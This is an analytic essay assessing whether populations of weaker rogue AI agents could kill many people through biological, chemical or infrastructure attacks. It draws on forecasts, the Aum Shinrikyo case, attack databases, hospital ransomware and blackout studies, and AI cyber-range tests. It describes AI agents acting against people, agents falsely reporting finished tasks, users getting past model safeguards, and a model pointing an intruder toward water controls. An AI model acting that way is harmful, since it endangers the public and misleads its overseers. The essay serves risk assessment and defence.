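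Experts and forecasters in a separate, larger survey also split into two camps over whether any known virus design would cause an epidemic if released. If none would, an attacker could do all the laboratory work correctly and still fail to start one. Much of the risk in Righetti's model therefore depends on a question that specialists can't settle and have good reason not to discuss in detail.

In the model, raising the laboratory success rate of people with bachelor's degrees to 10% would alone still leave expected deaths below 10,000 a year. If one in a million of them also attempted an attack each year, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year. AI that made an attack look easier could therefore raise the risk by increasing the number of people who try, even if it gave each of them only modest help.

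### What forecasters expect

The larger survey came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, they estimated the annual chance, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and the median expert put it at 0.3%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the experts' estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI had several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. For the virology test, the superforecasters' median rose only from 0.38% to 0.7%.

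These figures are not directly comparable with Righetti's. They require ten times as many deaths, but they are not limited to lone attackers.

AI models probably reached the virology result in 2025, so the experts' higher estimate, taken literally, may already apply. The laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that, because high test scores translated into little or no extra success in laboratory work. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the trial's results and then showed them the actual results. Most of them then slightly lowered their estimates for 2028. Superforecasters had predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology.

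The forecasters also considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the risk of a human-caused outbreak. This seems reasonable, since an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

### Danger thresholds and open-weight models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two danger levels for biology. A model reaches the lower level if it can substantially help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a dangerous weapon. The higher level covers helping experts or state programmes, for example to design a new and highly dangerous biological agent.

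Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the protections it reserves for the lower level because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that level. In Anthropic's trial, people using the model scored about 2.5 times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people without it, which was below the company's threshold of five times for serious concern. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5 that August, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

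The best models have therefore passed the lower threshold only in the sense that their developers no longer claim the models are below it. As of late 2026, no developer appears to have announced that a model had reached the higher threshold in biology. Bettelheim and Owens report that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five suspected cases of biological misuse, but did not take them as evidence that Claude was making a biological attack imminent.

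The restrictions on closed models have not always worked well. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI reported no difficulty getting past 2025 safeguards. It is also hard to refuse only harmful requests. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that information used to make a vaccine can also help create a biological weapon (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*).

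Open-weight models are roughly six to twelve months behind on other tasks. If the lag is the same in biology, the models available to rogue agents reached the level of Claude Opus 4 between late 2025 and mid-2026. The lag could be longer in biology than in programming, because developers can leave dangerous biological material out of the training data. Righetti lists such filtering among the safeguards that may already be available. Filtering works only if the developers of the strongest open-weight models use it and nobody later retrains those models on the omitted material.

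The laboratory trial used the best models of mid-2025 without their safety classifiers. Their age is a serious weakness for judging the frontier in late 2026, but it is less of a problem for judging weaker agents, because an agent on rented servers could probably have had something close to that a year later. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with open-weight models.

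### A rogue agent as the attacker

All of this research assumes a human attacker who uses AI. A rogue agent would be in a different position at each stage.

A sub-frontier agent would need no human for the written work. Models already do better alone than with a novice on many of the computer tests, so such an agent may plan and troubleshoot on paper better than a typical lone attacker.

An agent would also not get bored or discouraged the way people do. Righetti estimates that about a third of lone attackers who put in a month of effort would continue for three months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. This drop-out is one reason his estimates are low. A rogue population could return to the same project for years, provided its members kept the goal and passed on what they had learned.

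An agent would be worse off in the laboratory work. It would have to rely on people to do the work, and those with no relevant training would probably do about as well as the participants in the trial, of whom roughly one in 17 completed the central tasks. The participants had a stocked laboratory, a legitimate purpose and hourly pay, and they could see their own results. An agent's workers might have only the pay. Trained biologists would be much more likely to succeed, but also to understand what they were making. Automated laboratories could take over some of the work, though they still depend on trained staff.

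Models may improve on written tests faster than they remove this obstacle. A model that can watch live video and correct someone's technique might teach much of what novices learned from YouTube. Specialised biological models could also help by proposing designs that no one has published. Bettelheim and Owens report that a Stanford team used such a model to design a synthetic virus in 2026. The team members were professional scientists, so their success doesn't show that an agent with hired novices could do anything similar.

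It therefore seems unlikely that a sub-frontier agent could carry out a biological attack on its own in late 2026, mainly because the physical work is difficult and much less because the models lack knowledge. This conclusion would be much weaker if most novices succeeded in a trial with newer models.

### Screening of DNA orders

Laboratories routinely buy synthetic DNA from companies that make sequences to order. Many of these companies screen orders by comparing the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, checking that the customer is legitimate, and referring suspicious orders to a person for review.

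Screening is useful against AI because it doesn't depend on a model's developer. It applies equally to someone using a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. If the buyer is a rogue agent, checking the customer may matter more than checking the sequence, because the agent has no legal identity, laboratory or employer. It would need a person or an organisation to place the order, and a refused order could alert the authorities to both the agent and whoever ordered for it.

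The legal requirement to screen DNA orders is still weak. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework told recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen. A May 2025 executive order called for a revised framework within 90 days, but the government missed the deadline. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in early 2026, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require suppliers to screen whether or not the customer receives federal money, but Congress does not appear to have passed it by late 2026.

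Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, but they can't take effect until the European Parliament and the member states agree on them.

Many suppliers therefore screen voluntarily and bear a cost that their competitors may avoid, which is the main argument for making screening compulsory. A government could require it before anyone settles how much AI helps a novice, because the same rule would hinder a human attacker who used no AI.

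## Chemical attacks

Unlike a contagious disease, a chemical does not multiply after its release, so it kills only people who receive a lethal dose. To kill ten times as many people, an attacker needs roughly ten times as much of the chemical, or a way to get ten times as much to people. In practice, it usually takes more, because people flee and doctors begin treating the injured.

This limits what a small group can do. A larger quantity also takes more equipment, space and people to make, store and move.

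### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s, made the best-known attempt at mass killing with chemicals. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and later decided the sect should hasten it. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, controlled some two dozen properties there and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts its worldwide membership at about 50,000 and its assets at more than $1 billion.

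The sect became violent gradually. In 1988 its leaders secretly disposed of the body of a follower who had drowned by accident. The next year they killed a member who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1990 the sect ran for parliament and won almost no votes. Asahara then ordered work on weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

The sect first tried biological weapons. In 1990 it produced an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain a deadly toxin, and released large volumes of it in and around Tokyo. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, not even a member who had slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned. That autumn, police arrested three of the sect's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The sect expected a raid, so it dismantled its biological and chemical facilities.

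Aum's second biological programme, in 1992 and 1993, also harmed no one. Bleek thinks Aum probably never obtained a dangerous strain and would probably have failed at a later stage if it had. Rosenau (2001) had already noted in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that the sect failed despite its money, dedicated staff and strong motivation.

Aum's chemical programme ran alongside the biological one and eventually replaced it. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) counts ten chemical attacks by the sect between 1990 and 1995. The two best-known attacks used a nerve agent. The attack in Matsumoto in June 1994 killed eight people, one of whom died in 2008, and injured more than 500. The attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 or 14, depending on the count. Estimates of injuries in Tokyo range from about 1,000 to more than 6,000, probably because many of those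 who went to hospital had mild symptoms or none.

### Why Aum killed so few people

The most detailed explanation is in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig. The team interviewed former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row.

Danzig thought tacit knowledge mattered much more in the biological work than in the chemical work. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The sect's chief biologist had trained on viruses and had little feel for bacteria.

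The sect was also badly run. The same few leaders managed the weapons projects and did much of the routine work, even driving the trucks, and they exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) blames fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. For example, members went to Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines. The police were "remarkably lax", but their occasional actions made the sect shelve its weapons programmes several times.

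Fox News' *Study* reports the team's conclusion that Aum succeeded with its nerve agent because it persisted through years of trial and error. A population of rogue AIs could be at least as persistent, though a police raid could still deprive it of a workshop, materials and the people who worked there.

An AI agent might not manage the work any better. Hired workers could exaggerate their progress to the agent, as Aum's leaders did to Asahara, and it couldn't inspect the building in person. AI agents also sometimes report finishing tasks that they haven't finished.

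The agent's biggest disadvantage would be the lack of an inner circle. Bleek estimates that about a dozen of Aum's leaders personally carried out its crimes, including the attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the production plants, probably often without knowing what the plants were for. This supports the idea that people can do some of the work without knowing its purpose, but at Aum, people who did know supervised them and carried out the attacks. A rogue agent would have to recruit such people or do without them.

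Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think researchers overstate the importance of tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They use the case to argue about biological weapons, but it is better evidence about chemistry, and it is consistent with Danzig's view that chemical work is easier to learn from instructions. The case also shows that being able to carry out difficult syntheses is far from being able to kill on a large scale. The bomb killed eight people in Oslo in 2011, fewer than the 69 the same man shot dead that day.

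### Attacks since 1990

After Aum's Tokyo attack, several senior public figures predicted that terrorists would use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon to cause mass casualties within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). More than thirty years after the attack, no non-state group appears to have killed 1,000 people with a chemical.

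The University of Maryland keeps a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots and attacks by non-state groups, most of them ideologically motivated. In *Foundational Datasets*, Binder (2025) counts 284 attacks and attempts between 1990 and 2024, of which 83.5% involved a chemical. Only 65 of the 284 are known to have killed anyone through the chemical or other agent itself. Those 65 killed 546 people, about eight per attack. The number of deaths is unclear for 28 attacks, so the true total is probably higher.

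*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier version of the same database and found 965 deaths from chemical events between 1990 and 2020. Its figure is higher because it counted all deaths in an attack, apparently including those from explosions. This matters in Iraq, where insurgents carried out 15 chemical attacks in 2006 and 2007 that killed 115 people, according to *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*. A CIA officer who led operations against one group of bombers later said that the blasts, not the chemical, were killing people. Even on the higher count, three decades of chemical attacks by these groups killed fewer people than a single mass-casualty event as defined here.

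The deadliest attacks were much worse than the average. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) analysed 353 incidents from a different database, and the highest death toll was 200. It also found that incidents fell from 32 in 2016 to between three and five a year in 2020 and 2021.

More resources did not lead to mass deaths either. At least 43% of the attacks in Binder's data took place during an active insurgency. Insurgents often have more money than terrorist groups and a more stable place to work. Islamic State, which at one point ruled and taxed millions of people, produced its own chemical weapons and used them dozens of times, but the weapons remained fairly crude.

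Purely criminal attacks, which the Maryland researchers record separately, show that an attacker may not need much education. Binder identifies 12 individuals who each killed at least five people, for a total of 203 deaths. All had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Some attackers also harmed many more people than they intended, out of ignorance or indifference. A rogue agent that poorly understood what it had asked people to do could cause deaths in the same way.

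The record does not rule out a much larger attack. By a standard statistical rule, if something has not happened in *n* independent attempts, its probability per attempt could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. For the roughly 237 chemical attacks and attempts in Binder's data, that is 1.3%. Most of those attackers were not trying to kill a thousand people, so the figure is even less informative about an attacker who was.

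### Releases that killed thousands

Chemicals have killed thousands of people in a single release, but in circumstances very different from Aum's. In December 1984, about 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and spread through crowded neighbourhoods while people slept. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher. In 1988, Iraq's government killed thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons dropped from aircraft.

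| Event | Responsible | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matsumoto, 1994 | Aum Shinrikyo | 8 |
| Tokyo, 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | 13 or 14 |
| Deadliest incident in Castro-Delgado and colleagues' data | non-state attacker | 200 |
| Bhopal, 1984 | industrial accident | 3,787 confirmed by the state government |
| Halabja, 1988 | Iraqi government | about 3,200 to 5,000 |

Quantity alone does not explain these differences. According to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, Aum had acquired more than 100 tons of chemical ingredients, more than the amount of gas that escaped at Bhopal. But Aum still had to turn them into a weapon and deliver it, and it did both badly. At Bhopal, a company had already made the chemical and stored it next to a city. Iraq had a state weapons industry and an air force.

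### Are safeguards looking in the wrong place?

AI companies and governments may be so worried about pandemics that they neglect other weapons. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026), a commentary for RAND and Time, argues that safety work concentrates on the lone attacker with a virus. Some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but do not say whether the same models could help with a chemical or explosive attack.

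Hersman and Nelson argue that pandemic tests can't replace chemical ones because the technical steps differ, so a model that is useless for one kind of attack could help with the other. They also think that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a later biological one, and that companies that ignore chemical misuse may miss this warning. They propose that governments share classified intelligence with AI companies, which hold data on how suspicious users behave.

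Chemical attacks are more probable than biological ones. In Binder's data, they outnumber biological attacks by more than eight to one, and the only biological attacks since 2011 used toxins, which do not spread from person to person. But AI companies have a reason to put pandemics first. The Maryland data imply between 16 and 31 deaths a year from chemical attacks, depending on the count, whereas Righetti's central estimate for epidemics started by lone attackers is 2,000 a year at present. The comparison is rough, because his figure comes from a model and the Maryland figures come from past attacks, but the gap is large enough to justify the companies' priority. It doesn't justify leaving chemical risks untested, since a test costs little compared with training a model.

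There is little public evidence on what models can do. In May 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute reported that several models answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Open-weight models have almost certainly passed that level since. In July 2026, the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published the results of testing 27 models on questions about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and about a third gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack. These results cover several kinds of weapon, so they don't show how much of the help concerned chemicals.

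Specialised models can also propose new toxic substances. Tin and colleagues cite an experiment in which such a model took less than six hours to design molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. Many of these molecules might be impossible to make or too unstable to use.

No one appears to have published a chemical equivalent of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. AI might help novices more in chemistry than it did in that trial, if Danzig is right that chemical work depends less on practical feel. This is a guess until someone tests it, and any test would have to use harmless substances.

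### How many people a weak rogue population could kill

An attempt by weak rogue agents in late 2026 would most likely kill no one. If it succeeded, the record suggests that it would kill somewhere between a few people and several dozen. No incident in Castro-Delgado and colleagues' data killed as many as a few hundred. Even that smaller toll would require the agents to find people to do the work, and anyone willing to kill for them might choose an easier weapon. Binder found that 12 of 32 abandoned plots led to a later plot with conventional weapons.

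Many small attacks could in principle add up to mass casualties. Past attempts killed just under two people each on average, and at that rate killing 1,000 people would take about 520 attempts. Each attempt would use up materials and helpers and give investigators more evidence, so the agents would have to become much more effective or avoid being caught for a very long time.

The agents' circumstances would have to change greatly before they could kill thousands of people in one attack. They might gain a committed human group with premises and money, as Aum had, and give it the competent technical advice that Aum lacked. That would remove some causes of Aum's failure, but the group would still have to produce and deliver a large quantity without attracting the police. Automated laboratories could reduce the number of people needed, but most are built for small samples and can't necessarily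 scale up from grams to tonnes.

Industry stores toxic chemicals in bulk, so an attacker who caused a release from a plant would not need to make them. Tin and colleagues point to the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, the American security rules written for this danger, but Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023. Whether an agent could cause such a release over a network depends on how well plants separate their control and safety systems from the internet.

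## Attacks on critical infrastructure

Power grids, waterworks, hospitals and chemical plants already contain pumps and switches controlled by computers. An agent that took control of those computers could cause physical harm without hiring a courier or finding a laboratory, because the owners have already installed all the equipment. It would not need people to do physical work, the requirement that makes biological and chemical attacks so difficult for software.

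An attacker would still have to get through four stages before many people died:

1. Entry: getting into the organisation's computers, usually the ordinary business network.
2. Control: reaching the separate systems that run the physical process, and understanding them well enough to misuse them.
3. Lasting damage: causing a failure that the staff can't reverse within hours or days.
4. Harm to people: depriving enough people of something they need, for long enough that some of them die.

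Hospitals are a partial exception. Losing access to records and test results can harm patients even if the attacker never controls a machine.

### Where real attacks have stopped

Most attacks on industrial organisations never reach the machinery. The security company Kaspersky listed about forty such attacks in the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful got that far, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). When attackers did reach the machinery, the outcome depended mostly on how well they understood the plant. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. A program written to sabotage Israeli water plants contained a coding error and deleted itself before it did any harm.

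AI may supply some of the knowledge that attackers lack. The person who took some 400 million Mexican government records with the help of two commercial models also got into the business network of the water utility that serves Monterrey. The attacker was looking for data to steal until Claude identified a system connected to the water controls as a valuable target. Ordinary security measures stopped the attempt to enter that system. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Dragos, an industrial security firm, found no evidence that the attacker had compromised the controls.

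In July 2026, an attack with signs of Iranian involvement hit the control technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*. The attack does not appear to have caused any deaths. American agencies have since warned that AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to write malicious software for industrial equipment.

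The best-known cyberattacks on electricity supplies took place in Ukraine. In December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional companies. The number of people affected was larger, since a customer is usually a household or a business. Engineers restored the supply by hand within one to six hours. A year later, a second attack cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour. The security firm Dragos later concluded that the attackers had tried and failed to cause more lasting damage. In 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks, so these outages were the work of well-funded teams with months to prepare.

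Since October 2022, Russia has openly tried to disable the same Ukrainian grid, mainly with missiles and drones, which cause damage that can take months to repair. Russia would have had good reason to use hacking too if it could have done similar damage. States may hold back from cyberattacks to avoid retaliation, but that doesn't seem to explain Russia's choice, since it was already attacking the grid openly. Cyberattacks on Ukrainian utilities have continued, and one in January 2024 left more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv without heating for about two days in freezing weather.

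An intrusion at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 came closest to causing the kind of chemical release that could kill many people at once. The intruders reached the system that is supposed to prevent accidents, but the plant shut itself down safely and nobody was hurt. A capable attacker can therefore get through the separation between a plant's safety system and the outside world, but a mistake at that point may stop the plant instead of causing a disaster.

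### Ransomware and hospital deaths

Hospitals provide the clearest evidence that cyberattacks kill people. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand money to unlock them. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) matched such attacks on American hospitals with records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Patient numbers fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Deaths rose by 34–38% among patients already in hospital when the attack began, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

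Ransomware attacks on hospitals cause a large relative increase in a small risk of death. About 3 in 100 hospitalized Medicare patients normally die in hospital, and about 4 in 100 do during an attack, according to SecureWorld's (2024) report on an earlier version of the study. That version estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Including younger patients would raise the estimate, but even five times as many deaths would be only 210 to 335 across the United States in six years.

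At a rate of one extra death per 100 patients, an attack on a hospital with 300 inpatients would kill three people, so it would take more than 300 such attacks to kill 1,000. Criminal gangs already attack hospitals regularly, and a large population of rogue agents might manage 350 attacks over several years, which would kill about 1,050 people. That would be a mass-casualty event as defined here, even if the agents only wanted the ransoms. However, hospitals would have time to improve their backups over those years.

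The estimate leaves out people who were not yet in hospital. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of earlier research, cites a study of hospitals near one that had been attacked. Among people whose hearts stopped before they reached these neighbouring hospitals, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. A rate of 4.5% could be one patient in 22, so the study may have covered very few people.

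British evidence on whether cyberattacks on hospitals increase deaths is mixed. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted hospitals across the National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day that week, but found no increase in deaths in emergency departments. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a higher mortality index in 2017. The attack lasted about a week, so it could hardly have raised a full-year measure much. Hospitals with neglected computers may also have had other problems that raised mortality.

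In June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London. Two hospital groups postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025). The Independent reports that officials said 170 patients had been harmed. An investigation found that a long wait for a blood test result contributed to one patient's death. Claims Journal (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. The American estimates suggest that earlier attacks had also led to deaths, which nobody identified because a delay in treatment is rarely the only reason a sick person dies.

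### How many people die in large blackouts

No cyberattack is known to have caused a blackout long enough for researchers to measure its effect on deaths. The best evidence comes from outages with other causes.

| Outage | Cause | Time without power | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City, 2003 | grid failure | up to about 30 hours | about 90 excess deaths |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Hurricane Maria | weeks to 11 months | 2,975 excess deaths in about six months |
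| Texas, 2021 | winter storm | hours to several days | 246 in the state's count, about 700 excess deaths in another estimate |
| Spain, 2025 | technical failure | about 10 hours | 147 or 167 excess deaths over three days |

*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) cites earlier research that found accidental deaths rose by 122% and other deaths by 25% during a large blackout in New York. It also cites studies that found deaths rose by 2–6% in the one to three days after smaller outages in the city, and by about 11% after a blackout that followed a typhoon in Tokyo.

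The Iberian blackout, which cut power to more than 50 million people on 28 April 2025, shows how uncertain these counts are. Konstantinoudis and Riou estimate that 167 more people than expected died in Spain that day and over the next two, with a 95% range of 28 to 300. They found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week. Some of those who died may have been so frail that the blackout shortened their lives by only a few days. The paper gives the increase in Spain as 2.4%, which looks too low, because 167 is 4.8% of the 3,483 deaths that Spain's official monitoring system expected over the same three days.

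*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez et al., 2025) used that monitoring system and found 147 excess deaths, a 4.2% increase that was not statistically significant. The paper notes that similar rises have happened in ordinary years. So one of the largest blackouts in European history killed at most a few hundred people.

The deaths in Texas and Puerto Rico are harder to attribute to the loss of power, because the weather also killed people. In Texas, about two thirds of the deaths in the state's count came from exposure to cold. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 excess deaths there. The Puerto Rican figure is from researchers at George Washington University, who estimated that deaths were about 22% above normal from September 2017 to February 2018. A household survey led by Harvard researchers gave a higher estimate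 of 4,645 deaths by the end of 2017, but with a range from 793 to 8,498.

### A worked example

Suppose a blackout hits a region of ten million people, where 9 in every 1,000 die each year. That is about 247 deaths on an ordinary day. If deaths rise by 25%, as non-accidental deaths did in New York, the blackout adds about 62 deaths a day:

- After three days, it has killed about 185 people.
- After 16 days, it has killed 1,000, enough for a mass-casualty event.
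- After 162 days, more than five months, it has killed 10,000.
- It would take 44 years to kill a million.

For a short blackout, 25% is probably too high, since most of the studies found much smaller increases. For a long one, it is fairly close to the Puerto Rican estimate, though the hurricane also wrecked homes and roads. The longest blackout publicly attributed to a cyberattack appears to be the six-hour one in Ukraine in 2015. To kill a thousand people at the 25% rate, an attacker would have to keep the power off about 60 times as long, in a much larger region.

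The calculation assumes a constant daily death rate, which may not be true in a long outage. Hospitals have generator fuel and households have food and water, but these run out. When water treatment and pumping stop, people also face thirst and disease, so the second week could be much deadlier than the first.

The weather can make an even bigger difference. In 2023, Brian Stone of the Georgia Institute of Technology and colleagues modelled a blackout of several days during a heat wave in a hot American city where most people rely on air conditioning. They estimated that roughly 13,000 people, nearly 1% of the population, would die. That is far more than the worked example would predict, though in a real blackout people might leave or find cooler shelter than the simulation assumes. Extreme cold can also be dangerous, as Texas shows.

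Several services could also fail at once. People usually survive blackouts because help arrives from places that still have power. In 2025, for example, France and Morocco helped restart the Spanish grid. If neighbouring regions also lost power, and telephones, payment systems and fuel supplies failed too, repairs would take longer and less help would be available.

Even so, only an extreme combination of outage size, duration and death rate would cause a million extra deaths. If 300 million people lost power and their death rate rose by 25%, it would take about 18 months to reach that number. If their death rate quadrupled, it would take about 45 days. Governments would intervene in either case, and no cyberattack has come close to causing an outage on that scale.

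### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with security weaknesses built in. A model starts with access to the network and must carry out a long attack without human help. One range imitates a company's network with about 20 machines, and an attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and takes seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

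AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a new version of Claude Mythos Preview, then one of the strongest models, completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The new version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the industrial attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A version from a few months earlier had failed the industrial attack in AISI's testing, as had GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

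These networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show what would happen at a real utility. The tests also left out the initial break-in and the later stages of causing lasting damage and harming people. However, AISI found that models were still making progress when they reached the limit on how much text they could process, so the completion rates may understate what the models can do.

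Weaker models did much worse. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, kept pace with a stronger closed model up to step 11 of the company attack and then stalled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did not get as far. AISI could not tell whether the models lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan. Open-weight models seem further behind on long attacks than on short cyber tasks, where the gap is only a few months.

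A later open-weight model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's newest model has since solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor. There appears to be no published case of an open-weight model completing either of AISI's ranges.

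Open-weight models are cheap, however. According to AISI, one full attempt at the company attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A rogue population with a modest income could afford thousands of attempts, although repetition would not help if every copy stalled at the same point. Agents on household devices would be too slow to attack this way. The television boxes in Anthropic's test would take about eight years to generate the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for one attempt. An attempt would take less time than that, because much of the total is text that the model only has to read, which is faster, but it would still be impractically slow.

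### Planning an attack on a water plant

Another test measured the industrial knowledge that many human attackers lack. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about simulated industrial systems and asked them to plan attacks. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three leading commercial models produced a complete plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9–31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%, more than any of those three, and the best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2%.

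A weaker model can therefore sometimes plan an attack, though much less reliably than the best ones. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. Frenos did not show that they could find a target or carry out a plan without human direction. It also did not name the models, so outsiders can't check how old or how strong they were, and the company sells protection against such attacks.

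A real plant would be harder because no two are quite the same. An engineer learns how a plant behaves by working there for years, while an intruder usually has only documents and what it can find on the network. Experimenting on a running plant could alert the staff. But Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that AI could quietly map an industrial network without the time limits human hackers face. A rogue population that stayed undetected could spend years mapping one.

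### The campaign against fifty organisations

Attackers already use agents heavily in real campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to target roughly fifty organisations around the world in education, retail, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, government and other sectors. Lee reports that some of these organisations ran critical infrastructure. Two members of the group were undergraduates. The group had a lead agent divide the work among many other agents, and some of the research continued while the members were away.

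The group took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also reached a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them. Anthropic says the group concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims in China. Anthropic does not report any interference with electricity, water or other physical processes, but the campaign looks like espionage, so the group may never have wanted to interfere with them.

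Anthropic found no use of its two strongest model families, Fable and Mythos, in any of the cyber operations it described. The group used models from the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families, which may be the most important detail for judging weaker agents. GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on AISI's shorter cyber tasks. Rogue agents running open-weight models on good servers could therefore probably do some of the same work by now, and Anthropic could not stop them by closing an account, the way it stopped this group. But they would have to choose their own targets and recognise useful results, which the students did for their agents.

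Criminals are also building agents that need less supervision. In the summer of 2026, researchers at Symantec captured the instructions for one that could take up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Its designers wanted it to steal data and passwords and to mine cryptocurrency, which are typical ways to make money online and don't require physical damage.

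On this evidence, a sub-frontier agent in late 2026 could probably break into badly defended business networks and disrupt some hospitals, causing a small number of deaths. It is much less likely to be able to take over a well-run power or water system, and no public test suggests that it could shut one down for weeks.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

The same models can help defenders, who often get the best ones first. When AISI had models examine its own live systems, several found critical, previously unknown flaws, which its engineers fixed. In August 2026, OpenAI released a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to approved security professionals. According to Lee, it found unknown flaws in the engine that powers Google Chrome, and Google fixed them.

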